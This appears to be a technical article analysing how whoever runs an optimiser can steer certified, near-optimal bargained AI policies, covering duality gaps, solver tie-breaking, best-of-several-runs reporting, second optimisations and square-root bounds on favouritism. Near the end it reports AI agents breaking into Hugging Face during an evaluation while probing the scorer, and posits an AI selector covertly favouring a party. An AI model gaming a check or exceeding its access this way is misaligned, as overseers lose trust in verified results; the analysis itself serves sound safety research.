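# Selector discretion within optimality tolerances for bargained AI policies

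## Bargained AI policies and certificates of near-optimality

A policy is a rule that determines what an AI system does in each situation it can meet, sometimes by assigning probabilities to several actions. When one system serves several parties with different goals, the parties can bargain over its policy indirectly by agreeing on a formula that combines everyone's results under a policy into a single score. A program called an optimiser then searches for a policy with a high score. Because a large search rarely finds the exact optimum, the parties also agree on a tolerance, ε, and accept any policy that comes with a certificate, which is checkable data proving that the policy's score is within ε of the best possible.

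Usually many policies pass that check, and they treat the parties differently. A selector, which can be a person, organisation or program, has to pick one, and it can favour the same party every time without failing verification. Nobody appears to have deployed an AI system whose policy came from certified bargaining, so the evidence on this problem comes from mathematics and from markets and allocation systems where people already choose among near-optimal solutions.

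### Guaranteed-safe AI and the ARIA programme

Attaching certificates to AI systems is a goal of a research agenda called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the approach as having three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, so an error in the model carries over to the guarantee.

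Preferences enter through the specification, because somebody has to decide which effects are acceptable, and people who depend on the same system will disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues include in their definition that collective deliberation should ideally determine the risk criteria. One of their examples is an AI system that allocates a data centre's computing power among competing tenants.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research, committed £59 million to a programme along these lines. In its first programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) warned that even once engineers can build systems that certifiably follow arbitrary specifications, the specifications may leave out some of the people they affect. Dalrymple wanted processes through which diverse stakeholders could deliberate about acceptable risks, and "quantitative bargaining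 solutions" to help train certifiable systems with more than one objective.

In October 2024, ARIA followed with a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offering £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months of work on how the technology should fit into society. One listed problem was how to serve stakeholders with irreconcilable goals and risk tolerances. A suggested approach was to explore the available trade-offs and find a policy that implements the bargaining solution "in a reasonable number of iterations". A search limited in this way will normally stop short of the exact optimum, so a tolerance is needed. ARIA funded six teams. Judging by the titles listed in *Safeguarded AI*, the project closest to this problem is Markus Brill's at the University of Warwick, on aggregating safety preferences through social choice, the theory of how groups turn individual preferences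 into one decision.

The programme then changed course. In a 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said he now expected many of the machine-learning capabilities he had planned to fund to come online soon by default. Version 2.0 of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, appeared in May 2026 under a new director. It reports that the programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on the original workflow had become less likely. Cybersecurity became the first field of application. The new thesis still includes bargaining solutions and adds cases where information about preferences is partial or uncertain, but the call that funded such work has closed. The current programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, announces £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects and the end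 of plans for a second funding round on cyber-physical applications. Power grids and supply chains, where rival parties might bargain over a controller, are now a lower priority. A certified bargained policy from this programme therefore looks further off than it did in 2024.

### What the parties can attain

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. When there are several parties, each has its own reward function. A policy then yields a vector of utilities, one for each party, where a party's utility is its expected discounted total reward. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) and *Robust Markov Decision Processes*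 (Grand-Clément, 2026) both use vectors of this kind.

Suppose the data centre has two tenants, a hospital and a university, and only three deterministic policies are available. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. In this invented example, "Hospital first" gives the hospital a utility of 10 and the university 2, "Balanced" gives them 8 and 4, and "University first" gives them 2 and 6. On a graph, these are three isolated points.

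The operator can reach the points between these by randomising. Tossing a fair coin at the outset to choose between "balanced" and "university first" gives expected utilities halfway between theirs, at 5 and 5. Changing the odds moves the result along the line between the two, and mixing all three policies can give any point in a triangle. Grand-Clément proves more generally that when the transition probabilities are the same for every party, the attainable vectors form a polytope (a convex shape with flat sides) whose corners all come from deterministic policies.

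The proof represents a policy by the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. Utilities are linear in these frequencies, and the frequencies obey linear constraints because the flow into a state must equal the flow out of it. The operator does not need the coin toss at the outset, because any mixture of frequencies converts back into a policy that randomises state by state. The probability that this policy takes an action in a state is the frequency of that action in that state divided by the state's total frequency.

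Grand-Clément observes that randomisation leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to practitioners in fields such as healthcare. Parties who rule out randomisation can choose only among the isolated points.

The problem also gets harder when the parties disagree about how the world works as well as what they want. If each party has its own transition probabilities, the attainable set stays convex as long as policies may depend on the whole history, but policies that depend only on the current state can trace out a non-convex curve. Maximising even the plain average of two such parties' utilities becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Agreeing on one world model avoids both problems.

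### Three ways to score a policy

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy makes one party better off without making another worse off. An even mix of "hospital first" and "university first" is not Pareto optimal, because it gives 6 and 4, while "balanced" gives 8 and 4. But every policy on the two edges that meet at "balanced" is Pareto optimal, from 10 and 2 to 2 and 6, so the parties need a rule to narrow down these options.

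Most bargaining rules start from the disagreement point, the utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement. Suppose each tenant can rent computing elsewhere and get a utility of 2. A party's gain is its utility under the policy minus its disagreement utility, so the three deterministic policies give gains of (8, 0), (6, 2) and (0, 4), with the hospital's gain listed first.

A weighted sum multiplies each party's gain by an agreed weight and adds the results. It is the easiest rule to compute because, when the parties share a world model, it reduces to an ordinary decision process with one combined reward. If all the weights are positive, every policy that maximises the sum is Pareto optimal.

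The Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the gains together. A party with no gain brings the product to zero, so the rule will not sacrifice anyone entirely if an alternative exists. It also ignores units: doubling the scale on which the university reports its utility doubles every product and leaves the ranking alone. (A tolerance stated as an absolute number has no such immunity, and would have to double too.)

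Max-min makes the smallest gain as large as possible. The choice of units matters a great deal, because the rule compares one party's gain directly with another's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution removes this dependence on units by first dividing each party's gain by the most that party could gain without pushing anyone below the fallback, which is 8 for the hospital and 4 for the university. With two parties and a convex attainable set, maximising the smaller of the two fractions gives the solution. In the example, both fractions are 0.6.

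| Rule | Hospital's gain | University's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | anywhere from 6 to 8 | 8 minus the hospital's gain |
| Nash product | 6 | 2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Max-min of gains | 3 | 3 |

The choice of rule is therefore itself a large distributive decision, but one that the parties make openly and in advance.

### What a certificate proves

Dalrymple describes a certifying algorithm as one that returns, along with its answer, enough extra information for a very simple program to check the answer. This lets a powerful and opaque AI system do the searching while people trust only the checker. For a bargained policy, the checker needs the policy's score and a proven upper limit on the score of any policy. The difference between these two numbers is the duality gap.

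Suppose the optimiser offers a policy that runs "balanced" with probability 0.9 and "university first" with probability 0.1. The gains are 5.4 and 2.2, and the Nash product is 11.88. For the upper limit, write h and u for the two gains and pick any positive weights p and q. The product of two non-negative numbers never exceeds the square of their average, so

(p·h)(q·u) ≤ ((p·h + q·u)/2)², and hence h·u ≤ M²/(4pq),

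where M is the largest weighted sum p·h + q·u that any policy attains. With p = 2 and q = 5, the three corners give weighted sums of 16, 22 and 20. So M is 22, and no policy can have a Nash product above 484/40 = 12.1. The duality gap is 12.1 − 11.88 = 0.22. If the parties set ε at 0.25, the policy passes.

The true maximum is 12, and weights of 1 and 3 would have given exactly that bound. The policy falls short by only 0.12, and the other 0.10 of the gap arises because the bound is too high. An optimiser can therefore shrink the gap by finding better weights, without changing the policy. Finding the weights that give the lowest bound is the dual problem, which gives the duality gap its name.

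Checking corners one by one is practical for three policies but not for many more, since 20 states with two actions each already give over a million deterministic policies. The certificate therefore lists one number for each state. Each number must be at least the combined reward of any action in that state plus γ times the expected number at the next state, so the 20-state example requires checking only 40 inequalities. Such a list never understates what the best policy can achieve, because repeatedly applying the one-step update behind this inequality never raises the numbers as they approach the true optimum, a property that Grand-Clément proves. To get an upper limit on M, the checker averages the list over the starting states and subtracts the weighted fallback utilities.

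A tenant learns from a successful check that, in the agreed model and with the agreed utilities, no policy beats this one by more than ε. The tenant does not learn how many other policies would have passed, who chose this one from among them, or why. The hospital, for example, does not learn that "balanced", with a gap of 0.10 against the same bound, would also have passed and would have given it a gain of 6 instead of 5.4. The university does slightly better under the chosen policy than under "balanced", and both certificates are equally valid.

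### Exact ties and near-optimal policies

Roijers and colleagues distinguish situations by whether a separate selection phase follows the computation. If users cannot say in advance how they weigh the objectives, the algorithm returns a set of policies and users choose among them by whatever preferences they have. If the formula that combines the objectives is known beforehand, including its weights, the algorithm returns one policy and there is no selection phase. A bargaining rule puts the parties in the second situation only when the optimum is unique and the optimiser finds it exactly.

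The optimal policy is not unique when policies tie exactly for the highest score, which can happen even at ε = 0. Under the equal-weight sum, "hospital first" and "balanced" both score 8, as does every mixture of them, so the university's gain can be anything from 0 to 2 without lowering the score. A slight change in the weights breaks this tie.

Other ties come from the max-min objective itself. Grand-Clément gives an example with two models that have the same rewards but different transitions. Every optimal policy has a return of exactly 1 in the first model and between 1 and 2 in the second. The first action determines the return in the first model, so later actions matter only in the second. Max-min depends only on the smaller return, so all these policies tie, even though a return of 2 in the second model is better than 1 and doesn't lower the return in the first.

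Maximising the Nash product leaves the selector less discretion. If the attainable set is convex and some policy gives everyone a positive gain, exactly one vector of gains maximises the product, because an even mixture of two different maximisers would have a higher product than either. Several policies may produce that vector, but the parties' modelled utilities give them no reason to prefer one over another. This guarantee can fail if randomising is banned. For example, two isolated policies with gains of (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have a product of 12, so whoever breaks the tie decides which party gets the larger gain.

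Near-optimal alternatives appear whenever ε is above zero, under the Nash product or any other rule, without any coincidence or special structure. The parties' gains can change by a larger proportion than the score does. The acceptable set, which is all the policies that would pass at the agreed tolerance, then contains different bargains, and the selector has several ways to steer towards one of them. More computing can justify a smaller ε and exclude these alternatives, but exact ties remain however precisely the optimiser works.

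## How whoever runs the optimiser can steer the result

Optimisation software has to return one answer even when several are equally good, so something in the software or its settings has to break the tie. The result can be unfair without anyone intending it. Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues (2023), in *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences*, give a small example. A school has three places left and five applicants, two of them twins who will only come together. The variable x₁ is 1 if the school admits the twins and 0 if it doesn't, and x₂, x₃ and x₄ do the same for the other three applicants. The school wants to fill as many places as it can:

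maximise 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, subject to 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≤ 3.

The two expressions are identical, so the capacity limit proves that no choice can fill more than three places. Four choices fill exactly three places: the twins plus any one of the others, or the three others without the twins. All four have a duality gap of zero, and a checker has no grounds for preferring any of them.

Demeulemeester and colleagues gave this problem to two commercial solvers, Gurobi 9.1.1 and CPLEX 12.9, at their default settings. Regardless of the order of the variables, both solvers always admitted the three single applicants, so the twins never got a place even though they appear in three of the four optimal solutions. A lottery that picked the three singles 40% of the time and each of the other solutions 20% of the time would have given every applicant a 60% chance. Nothing suggests that either company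 meant to exclude twins, and the researchers could see no clear reason for the pattern.

This example depends on an exact tie, but a selector with a positive tolerance does not need one. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, notes that in a Markov decision process with rewards drawn from a continuous distribution, ties between optimal policies that behave differently have probability zero, while many reward functions may have several differently behaving policies within ε of the optimum. Practical models often have round or repeated numbers, which make exact ties more likely, and Gurobi's *Concurrent Optimizer* manual page describes multiple optimal solutions as "quite common".

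### When the solver stops and where it starts

If the parties rule out randomisation, finding the best policy becomes an integer program, a problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers usually use branch and bound. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the easier problem, called the relaxation, which gives an upper bound on the score. It then splits the problem into cases, solves the relaxation of each, and discards any case that cannot beat the best valid solution found so far. The upper bound falls and the best solution improves, and the solver stops when the gap between them is within the tolerance.

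Whoever decides when to stop the search therefore decides which solution is adopted. In the data-centre example, with ε at 0.25, both "balanced" and a mix of 90% "balanced" and 10% "university first" pass the check. If the search finds the mix first, a selector who favours the university can stop there, while one who favours the hospital can continue until the search reaches "balanced". Neither has to explain the decision, because both policies are within the agreed tolerance.

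A time limit can have the same effect by accident. According to Gurobi, results under a wall-clock limit can change with the machine's workload, and it offers a limit on computing work as a reproducible substitute. Users can also program their own stopping conditions. Demeulemeester and colleagues made their solver stop as soon as the upper bound fell below a known value. A selector could similarly make the solver stop once its current policy passes the check and gives a favoured party enough.

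The result can also depend on the starting conditions. Gurobi uses pseudo-random numbers to break ties throughout the search, including when it decides how to split a problem into cases. The numbers come from a seed, which is 0 unless the user changes it. Runs with the same inputs, settings, computer and software version are identical. But the result may change if the user changes the seed, supplies a different starting solution, rounds the coefficients differently or reorders the variables. Some of these changes happen unnoticed, for example when a Python script stores the variables in a set, which has no fixed order.

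Small changes can have large effects because the relaxation may itself have several optimal solutions. *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (2026) points out that these solutions all give the same bound but can lead the solver to split the problem differently, so the searches diverge.

Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (2026), in *When Solvers Get Moody*, measured how much a solver's performance varies when only the seed and the order of the variables and constraints change. They ran the solver SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 problems, with a four-hour limit. On one problem, most runs finished in well under a minute, but 11 were still going after four hours. On many others, performance hardly varied. The study recorded running time, final gap and search effort, so it doesn't show how much changing the seed would affect any party's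 utility. But the results make it plausible that two runs stopped at the same moment would have different solutions.

Whoever writes the problem down can steer the result before the solver runs. Modellers often speed up the search by adding constraints that remove some optimal solutions but keep at least one. Demeulemeester and colleagues warn that this can distort how the people involved are treated. In the school example, adding x₁ = 0 leaves the maximum at three but excludes the twins. A developer who wanted the twins admitted could instead count them as 2.5 places rather than 2 in the objective. Any solution with the twins and one other applicant then scores 3.5, against 3 for the three singles, so every optimal solution admits the twins. Such a solution still fills three places, so it is also optimal under the original objective.

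### Corner solutions and central solutions

If randomisation is allowed and the world model is shared, maximising a weighted sum or the smallest gain is a linear program, meaning that the objective and constraints are all linear. The optimal solutions form either a single point or a flat face, such as an edge. When they form a face, the choice of algorithm affects which optimal point the optimiser returns.

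The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the feasible region and ends at a corner. Interior-point methods move through the inside of the region and end at the centre of the optimal face, as Rothberg (2025) explains in *Backing PDHG into a Corner*. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) identifies this point as the analytic centre. When the variables only have to be non-negative, this is the point on the face that maximises the product of all the variables that can be positive.

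Under the equal-weight sum, "hospital first" and "balanced" tie, with gains of (8, 0) and (6, 2). If the variables are the probabilities of the three policies, the simplex method returns one of the two tied policies outright, so the university gains either 0 or 2. An interior-point method returns an even mix of the two, with gains of (7, 1).

That apparently fair compromise depends on how the developer wrote the problem. If the developer lists "balanced" twice under different names, there are three tied entries and the analytic centre gives each a probability of one third. "Balanced" then gets two thirds of the probability, and the university's gain rises from 1 to 1.33, even though the operator's options haven't changed.

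Users seldom see the central solution because solvers normally follow an interior-point run with crossover, a step that converts the answer into a corner. Rothberg, who works at Gurobi, says in *Concurrent Crossover for PDHG* (2025) that users rarely turn crossover off. A newer method, PDHG, runs well on graphics processors and does not tend to finish at either the centre or a corner. It also usually stops with much larger errors than the older methods.

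By default, Gurobi runs two versions of simplex and an interior-point method side by side on a linear program and returns the answer from whichever finishes first. If they finish at nearly the same time, repeated runs of the same problem can produce different optimal solutions. An operator can avoid this by naming one algorithm in the settings, but the operator is then choosing which kind of solution the parties get.

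### Reporting the best of several runs

A selector who doesn't understand the solver's habits can simply run it many times and report the run that suits a favoured party. Suppose that honest runs give party A a share of the total gain anywhere from 45% to 55%, with every value in between equally likely. One run gives 50% on average. If the selector makes k independent runs and reports the best one for A, the average becomes

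45 + 10k/(k + 1).

The reason is that k random points cut the interval into k + 1 pieces of equal average length, and the highest point has k of those pieces below it. Three runs give A an average of 52.5%, nine give 54% and 99 give 54.9%. Most of the advantage comes from the first few runs, and A can never get more than 55%.

If the parties renew their policy every month, party A will average 54% under a selector who makes nine runs each time, compared with 50% under one who makes a single run. Each reported policy has a valid certificate, and if the selector publishes the seed, anyone with the same setup can rerun the solver and get the same policy. However, the evidence of favouritism is in the other eight runs, which only the selector saw.

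Users also have an ordinary reason to make many runs. Adegbindin and colleagues describe a technique called bet-and-run, in which the user starts several short runs with different seeds and continues only the most promising. An honest user judges promise by the score or the gap, but someone who judged it by party A's share would leave similar traces on the computer.

The calculation assumes that runs are independent and evenly spread, but neither may be true of real solvers. In the school example, every reordering of the variables gave the same answer, so a hundred such runs would not help the twins. Even when random reordering does change the answer, it can leave a bias in place. In Demeulemeester and colleagues' kidney-exchange tests, some patients still had almost no chance of selection. Whoever uses best-of-k reporting can choose only from the answers the solver produces, which may cover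 only a small part of the acceptable set.

### Optimising a second time

A selector can get round that limit by running the solver twice to find the acceptable policy that is best for one party. The first run finds the highest score, or an upper bound close to it. The second maximises that party's utility, with the added constraint that the score must stay within ε of the value found in the first run.

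Take the Nash product in the data-centre example, where the maximum is 12 and the tolerance is 0.25. A selector who favours the university looks at mixtures of "balanced" and "university first". If t is the probability of "university first", the hospital gains 6 − 6t and the university gains 2 + 2t, so the product is

(6 − 6t)(2 + 2t) = 12(1 − t²).

The product of the two gains must be at least 11.75, so t can be at most about 0.144. At that limit, the university gains 2.29 instead of 2, and the hospital gains 5.13 instead of 6. A selector who favours the hospital mixes in "hospital first" instead, but can raise the hospital's gain only to 6.06, so the same tolerance is much more useful to a selector who favours the university.

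None of this requires unusual software. When randomisation is allowed and the parties share a world model, the second problem has a linear objective and convex constraints, which standard methods handle well. Researchers already run such second optimisations for innocent purposes. Demeulemeester and colleagues use them to find the highest and lowest utility each party can get from the optimal solutions. These values serve as reference points for fair lotteries, and finding them takes two extra solves per party. They also extend the method to near-optimal solutions by letting the score fall short of the optimum by at most a fraction ε.

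Rothberg's corner-seeking experiments use a version for exact ties, building on earlier work by Ge, Wang, Xiong and Ye. The first solve shows which variables would worsen the score if they moved. The software fixes those variables. Every remaining solution is optimal, so the software can then optimise any new objective. Rothberg used a random objective because the aim was to reach a corner and speed up crossover. A selector would use a party's utility instead.

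The second optimisation adds a noticeable but manageable amount of computing. Rothberg tried the method on 63 linear programs chosen because they appeared to have very large sets of optimal solutions. In the 54 cases where the second optimisation finished within an hour, it typically took about four times as many iterations as the first. That figure is for PDHG, and Rothberg says interior-point methods are much less sensitive to a change of objective.

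### Who supplies the upper bound

The selector usually supplies both the policy and the upper bound that make up the certificate. A loose bound uses up some of the tolerance, which leaves the selector less of it for favouring anyone.

The first bound on the Nash product in the data-centre example was 12.1. A selector who has only this bound can offer policies with a product of at least 11.85, which limits t to about 0.112 and the university's gain to 2.22. With the exact bound of 12, the university's gain can reach 2.29. Better mathematics has made the certificate more accurate and given the selector more room for favouritism at the same time. (The parties could respond by lowering ε.)

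A selector can also use a loose bound to reject someone else's proposal. Suppose the hospital proposes an alternative policy with a product of 11.80. The true shortfall is 0.20, which is within the tolerance, but the gap to a bound of 12.1 is 0.30, so the proposal fails. A selector who is the only source of bounds can therefore use a tight one to certify its own choice and a loose one to turn down other proposals. Requiring every proposal to be tested against the tightest bound anyone has proved would prevent this, since an upper bound applies to all policies and not just the one it came with.

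The reported gap is also only an upper limit on how far a policy's score falls below the optimum. Gurobi's solver reports the difference between the bound and the score as a fraction of the score, and for integer programs it stops by default at 0.01%, according to Gurobi's *MIPGap* manual page. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* describes runs that find the exact optimum early, while the reported gap is still 40%, and spend the rest of their time lowering the bound. When a policy's gap is near the tolerance, an observer can't tell from the gap whether the selector gave up score to help a party or just had trouble proving a good bound.

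### Different kinds of selector

The developer who writes the model acts first, often before anyone knows the parties' final utilities. They choose the formulation, the order of the variables and the default settings, which affect every later run. To steer the result, however, they have to predict which party a choice will help. This can be easy when the choice removes certain solutions, as the constraint x₁ = 0 does, and close to impossible when it only reorders the input.

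The operator has more direct control because it can see how a policy treats each party before deciding whether to report it. It can therefore stop at a convenient moment, report the best of several runs or optimise a second time. It can also change methods from one renewal to the next. If one organisation is both developer and operator, it has all of these options.

A solver vendor influences far more decisions than an operator does, but knows far less about each one. The software receives columns of numbers, normally with nothing to show which column belongs to the twins. Deliberate favouritism by a vendor therefore seems unlikely, though an accidental bias could recur for every customer with a similar problem. An upgrade could also remove or reverse the bias, because Gurobi promises identical results only within the same version. An operator who had noticed the bias could choose the solver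 or version that favours the result they want.

Letting every party submit its own certified policy would end the operator's monopoly, but it would favour parties with more computing power. Adegbindin and colleagues made 100 runs on a problem that had no known proof of optimality at the time. Two of the runs found one, the first in about two minutes and the second in nearly three hours. On those figures, a party has about a 2% chance of getting the tight bound with one run and about an 87% chance with 100, though two successes are too few for a precise estimate. The party with more computing power could then certify a policy tilted in its own favour, while the other might fail to certify an equally good policy. The advantage lasts until the bound becomes public, so it matters most when parties submit sealed proposals at the same time.

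The last kind of selector is an AI system that produces both the policy and the proof, much as Dalrymple planned. Such a system could do everything an operator can, on every run and without any visible extra step. It might favour a party because someone instructed it to, or because its training left it with a tendency nobody has noticed.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that AI systems pay attention to how a check works as well as to the task. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. This is a reason not to assume that a system searching for policies will ignore everything except the agreed score, although the incident didn't involve bargaining and doesn't show that an AI system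 would favour one party over another.

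## How far a tolerance lets one party's outcome move

Every way of steering the result has the same limit, because the chosen policy still has to pass the check. Write W(π) for the score of a policy π under the agreed rule, and W* for the highest score that any policy reaches. At tolerance ε, the acceptable set contains every policy with

W(π) ≥ W* − ε.

A party's range runs from the lowest to the highest utility that a selector can give it by choosing among the policies in this set.

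The ranges are easy to compare in an example where parties A and B divide 100 hours of machine time and get none if they fail to agree. Each party's gain is the number of hours it receives, so if A gets x hours, B gets 100 − x.

### Computing a party's range

Finding a party's range takes two extra optimisations. One maximises the party's utility within the tolerance, as a selector favouring that party would, and the other minimises it. Any party with access to the model can run both before agreeing to a tolerance to learn how much it could lose.

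If the parties share a world model and policies can randomise, the tolerance only adds convex constraints to the original problem. A weighted sum adds one linear constraint. Max-min adds one for each party, requiring that party's gain to be at least the best possible minimum gain minus ε. The Nash product adds a convex constraint that keeps the sum of the parties' log gains above a fixed level. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses convex programmes of this kind, over the frequencies with which a policy takes each action, to find fair policies in polynomial time. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) notes that the set of possible frequencies is compact, so some policy reaches each end of the range of a party's outcome.

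Biologists run the same calculation, called flux variability analysis, on models of metabolism. *Conservation of high-flux backbone in alternate optimal and near-optimal flux distributions* (2009) explains that a cell model can have so many reaction patterns with the same optimal growth rate that listing them all is impractical. Biologists therefore fix growth at its maximum and find the lowest and highest rate at which each reaction can run. *FBApro* (2026) describes a version that requires growth to reach only a chosen fraction of its maximum and solves two linear programs per reaction.

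The extra work can take much longer than finding a single policy. Demeulemeester and colleagues timed a related calculation for exact ties. In simulated kidney exchanges with 70 patient–donor pairs, finding one optimal solution took 0.03 seconds on average, and working out which patients received a transplant in all, some or none of the optimal solutions took about a second. In the slowest group of scheduling problems, with 25 jobs each, the same two steps took about 1 second and 79 seconds.

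Useful limits don't require an exact value of W*. In the data-centre example, with ε at 0.25 and only the loose upper bound of 12.1 on W*, a selector could certify a gain of up to 2.22 for the university. One of the optimiser's policies scored 11.88, so W* is at least 11.88 and any policy within the tolerance must score at least 11.63. Maximising the university's gain among policies that score at least 11.63 gives 2.35, so its highest possible gain within the tolerance is between 2.22 and 2.35.

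Each range describes one party, and the parties cannot all reach the top of their ranges together. If A's and B's ranges both run from 45 to 55 hours, a policy that gives A 55 hours leaves B with 45.

Milani Fard and Pineau (2011), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, developed menus of near-optimal treatments so that a doctor could choose among them using facts missing from the model, such as side effects or costs. Their guarantee covers every combination of choices from the menus. To find the worst combination, they reverse the sign of the rewards and solve for the optimum. The same method finds the bottom of a party's range by ordinary maximisation. However, their doctor chooses for one patient, and when a score combines the gains of several parties, a choice that barely changes the score can still greatly reduce one party's gain.

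### Why a smaller tolerance never widens the range

A policy within 0.25% of the best score is also within 1% of it. In general, the set of acceptable policies at a smaller tolerance lies inside the set at a larger one. Removing policies from a set cannot raise a party's maximum utility or lower its minimum, so as the tolerance ε falls, each party's range of possible utilities shrinks or stays the same.

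A tighter tolerance narrows the range of outcomes a selector can choose from, but the policy it picks may still be worse for one party. A selector with a 1% tolerance might give A and B 50 hours each, while a less scrupulous one with a 0.25% tolerance might give A 52.5. B is then worse off under the tighter tolerance, even though B's worst possible outcome has improved.

Nor does the range have to shrink to a single point. It shrinks to whatever the exact ties allow, which can be everything.

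### Three rules for the same 100 hours

Under an equal-weight sum, every split of the 100 hours scores 100, so all of them pass at ε = 0 and A's outcome can be anywhere from 0 to 100.

The Nash product is highest at 50 hours each, where it equals 2,500. If A gets 50 + d hours, the product is

(50 + d)(50 − d) = 2,500 − d².

A tolerance of 1% allows a shortfall of 25, so d can range from −5 to 5 and A can receive between 45 and 55 hours.

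Max-min scores a policy by the smaller of the two gains, and its optimum also gives each party 50 hours. A 1% tolerance requires each party to get at least 49.5 hours, so A gets between 49.5 and 50.5.

| Tolerance | Equal-weight sum | Nash product | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 0 to 100 | 49.5 to 50.5 | 49.995 to 50.005 |
| 0.25% | 0 to 100 | 47.5 to 52.5 | 49.875 to 50.125 |
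| 1% | 0 to 100 | 45 to 55 | 49.5 to 50.5 |

The same percentage tolerance allows much more movement under the Nash product than under max-min, because the product is almost flat near its peak. Moving one hour from B to A lowers the product by only 0.04%, from 2,500 to 2,499, but lowers the smaller gain by 2%. To match the range that max-min allows at a 1% tolerance, the parties would need a tolerance of 0.01% on the product, which normally takes more computing to certify.

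*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three families of rule to an engineering problem, in which solar producers' combined output would overload the local grid and the operator has to cut some of it. The operator can minimise the total cut, minimise the largest cut, or maximise the sum of the logarithms of each producer's accepted output, which is equivalent to maximising the Nash product. If the only constraint is a limit on total output, minimising the total cut has the same weakness as the equal-weight sum in the 100-hour example. Any division of the cuts is optimal as long as the operator uses the full capacity, even if one producer bears as much of the loss as possible.

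### The square-root bound for the Nash product

The 10% shift in A's gain is the largest possible in any two-party bargain with a 1% tolerance on the Nash product, as long as the attainable set is convex. A similar limit holds for any number of parties and follows from two inequalities.

Compare each party's gain under some policy with its gain at the Nash optimum, and call the ratio r. A party with r = 1.1 gets 10% more than at the optimum. Ebadian, Freeman and Shah (2024), in *Harm Ratio*, prove that if the attainable set is convex and compact, every policy for n parties satisfies

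r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ n.

They note that the result is well known and goes back to Kelly's work on communication networks. Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose the ratios under some policy added up to more than n. Mix a small probability α of that policy into the Nash optimum. Each party's gain is then multiplied by 1 + α(r − 1), so the sum of the log gains rises by approximately

α(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ − n),

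which is positive. The mixture would have a higher Nash product than the optimum, which is impossible.

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) states the condition more intuitively: when the parties move away from the Nash optimum, their percentage gains and losses never add up to more than zero. Therefore, no policy gives a party more than n times its Nash gain, however large the tolerance.

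The second inequality is the tolerance itself. It is convenient to measure ε on the logarithmic scale here, so that a policy passes if

log r₁ + log r₂ + … + log rₙ ≥ −ε.

A shortfall of 1% in the product corresponds to ε = −log 0.99, or about 0.01005.

Now suppose the selector wants to raise one party's gain by a fraction δ. That party's ratio becomes 1 + δ, and the others' ratios can add up to at most n − 1 − δ. For a fixed sum, a product is largest when its factors are equal, so the selector does best by taking the same fraction, δ/(n − 1), from everyone else. The policy then passes if

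(1 + δ)(1 − δ/(n − 1))^(n−1) ≥ e^(−ε).

With two parties, the left side is 1 − δ², so the largest possible shift is exactly

δ = √(1 − e^(−ε)).

With more parties there is no such tidy formula, but expanding the logarithms for small δ gives

δ ≈ √(2ε(n − 1)/n).

The possible shift is proportional to the square root of the tolerance, so the parties have to divide the tolerance by four to halve the shift, and by 100 to reduce it to a tenth.

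A selector can also favour several parties at once. If ten parties share 100 hours equally at the Nash optimum, and the tolerance is 1% of the product, the selector can give one party an extra 1.4 hours. It could instead give five parties an extra 0.45 hours each, which moves 2.2 hours in total. A coalition of half the parties therefore gains more in total from a cooperative selector than any single party could, though each member gains less.

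### Flat frontiers and corners

How close a selector can get to the bound depends on the shape of the frontier, the edge of the attainable set where no party can gain without another losing. The shift reaches the bound when the frontier is flat in the direction the selector wants to go, so that the percentage gains and losses add up to zero, as in the 100-hour example. If the Nash optimum is at a corner, the shift can be much smaller.

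The data-centre example has both, so the same tolerance helps the university much more than the hospital. Its Nash optimum is the "balanced" policy, which gives the hospital a gain of 6 and the university a gain of 2. Mixing in "university first" raises the university's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the hospital's, so the university's gain can rise by the full amount the bound allows. A tolerance of 0.25 on a product of 12 gives δ = √(0.25/12), or about 0.144, which matches the rise from 2 to 2.29 found earlier.

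In the other direction, the hospital's gain rises by 1% for every 3% that the university loses. More generally, suppose that each 1% for the favoured party costs the others c% between them, with c greater than 1. For small shifts, the sum of the logarithms falls by (c − 1)δ, and therefore

δ ≈ ε/(c − 1).

This shift is proportional to the tolerance, not to its square root. Here ε is about 0.021 on the logarithmic scale and c is 3, so the hospital's gain can rise by only about 1%, from 6 to 6.06. Cutting the tolerance to a quarter also cuts the hospital's maximum extra gain to about a quarter, from 0.062 to 0.016, but it cuts the university's only by half, from 0.29 to 0.14.

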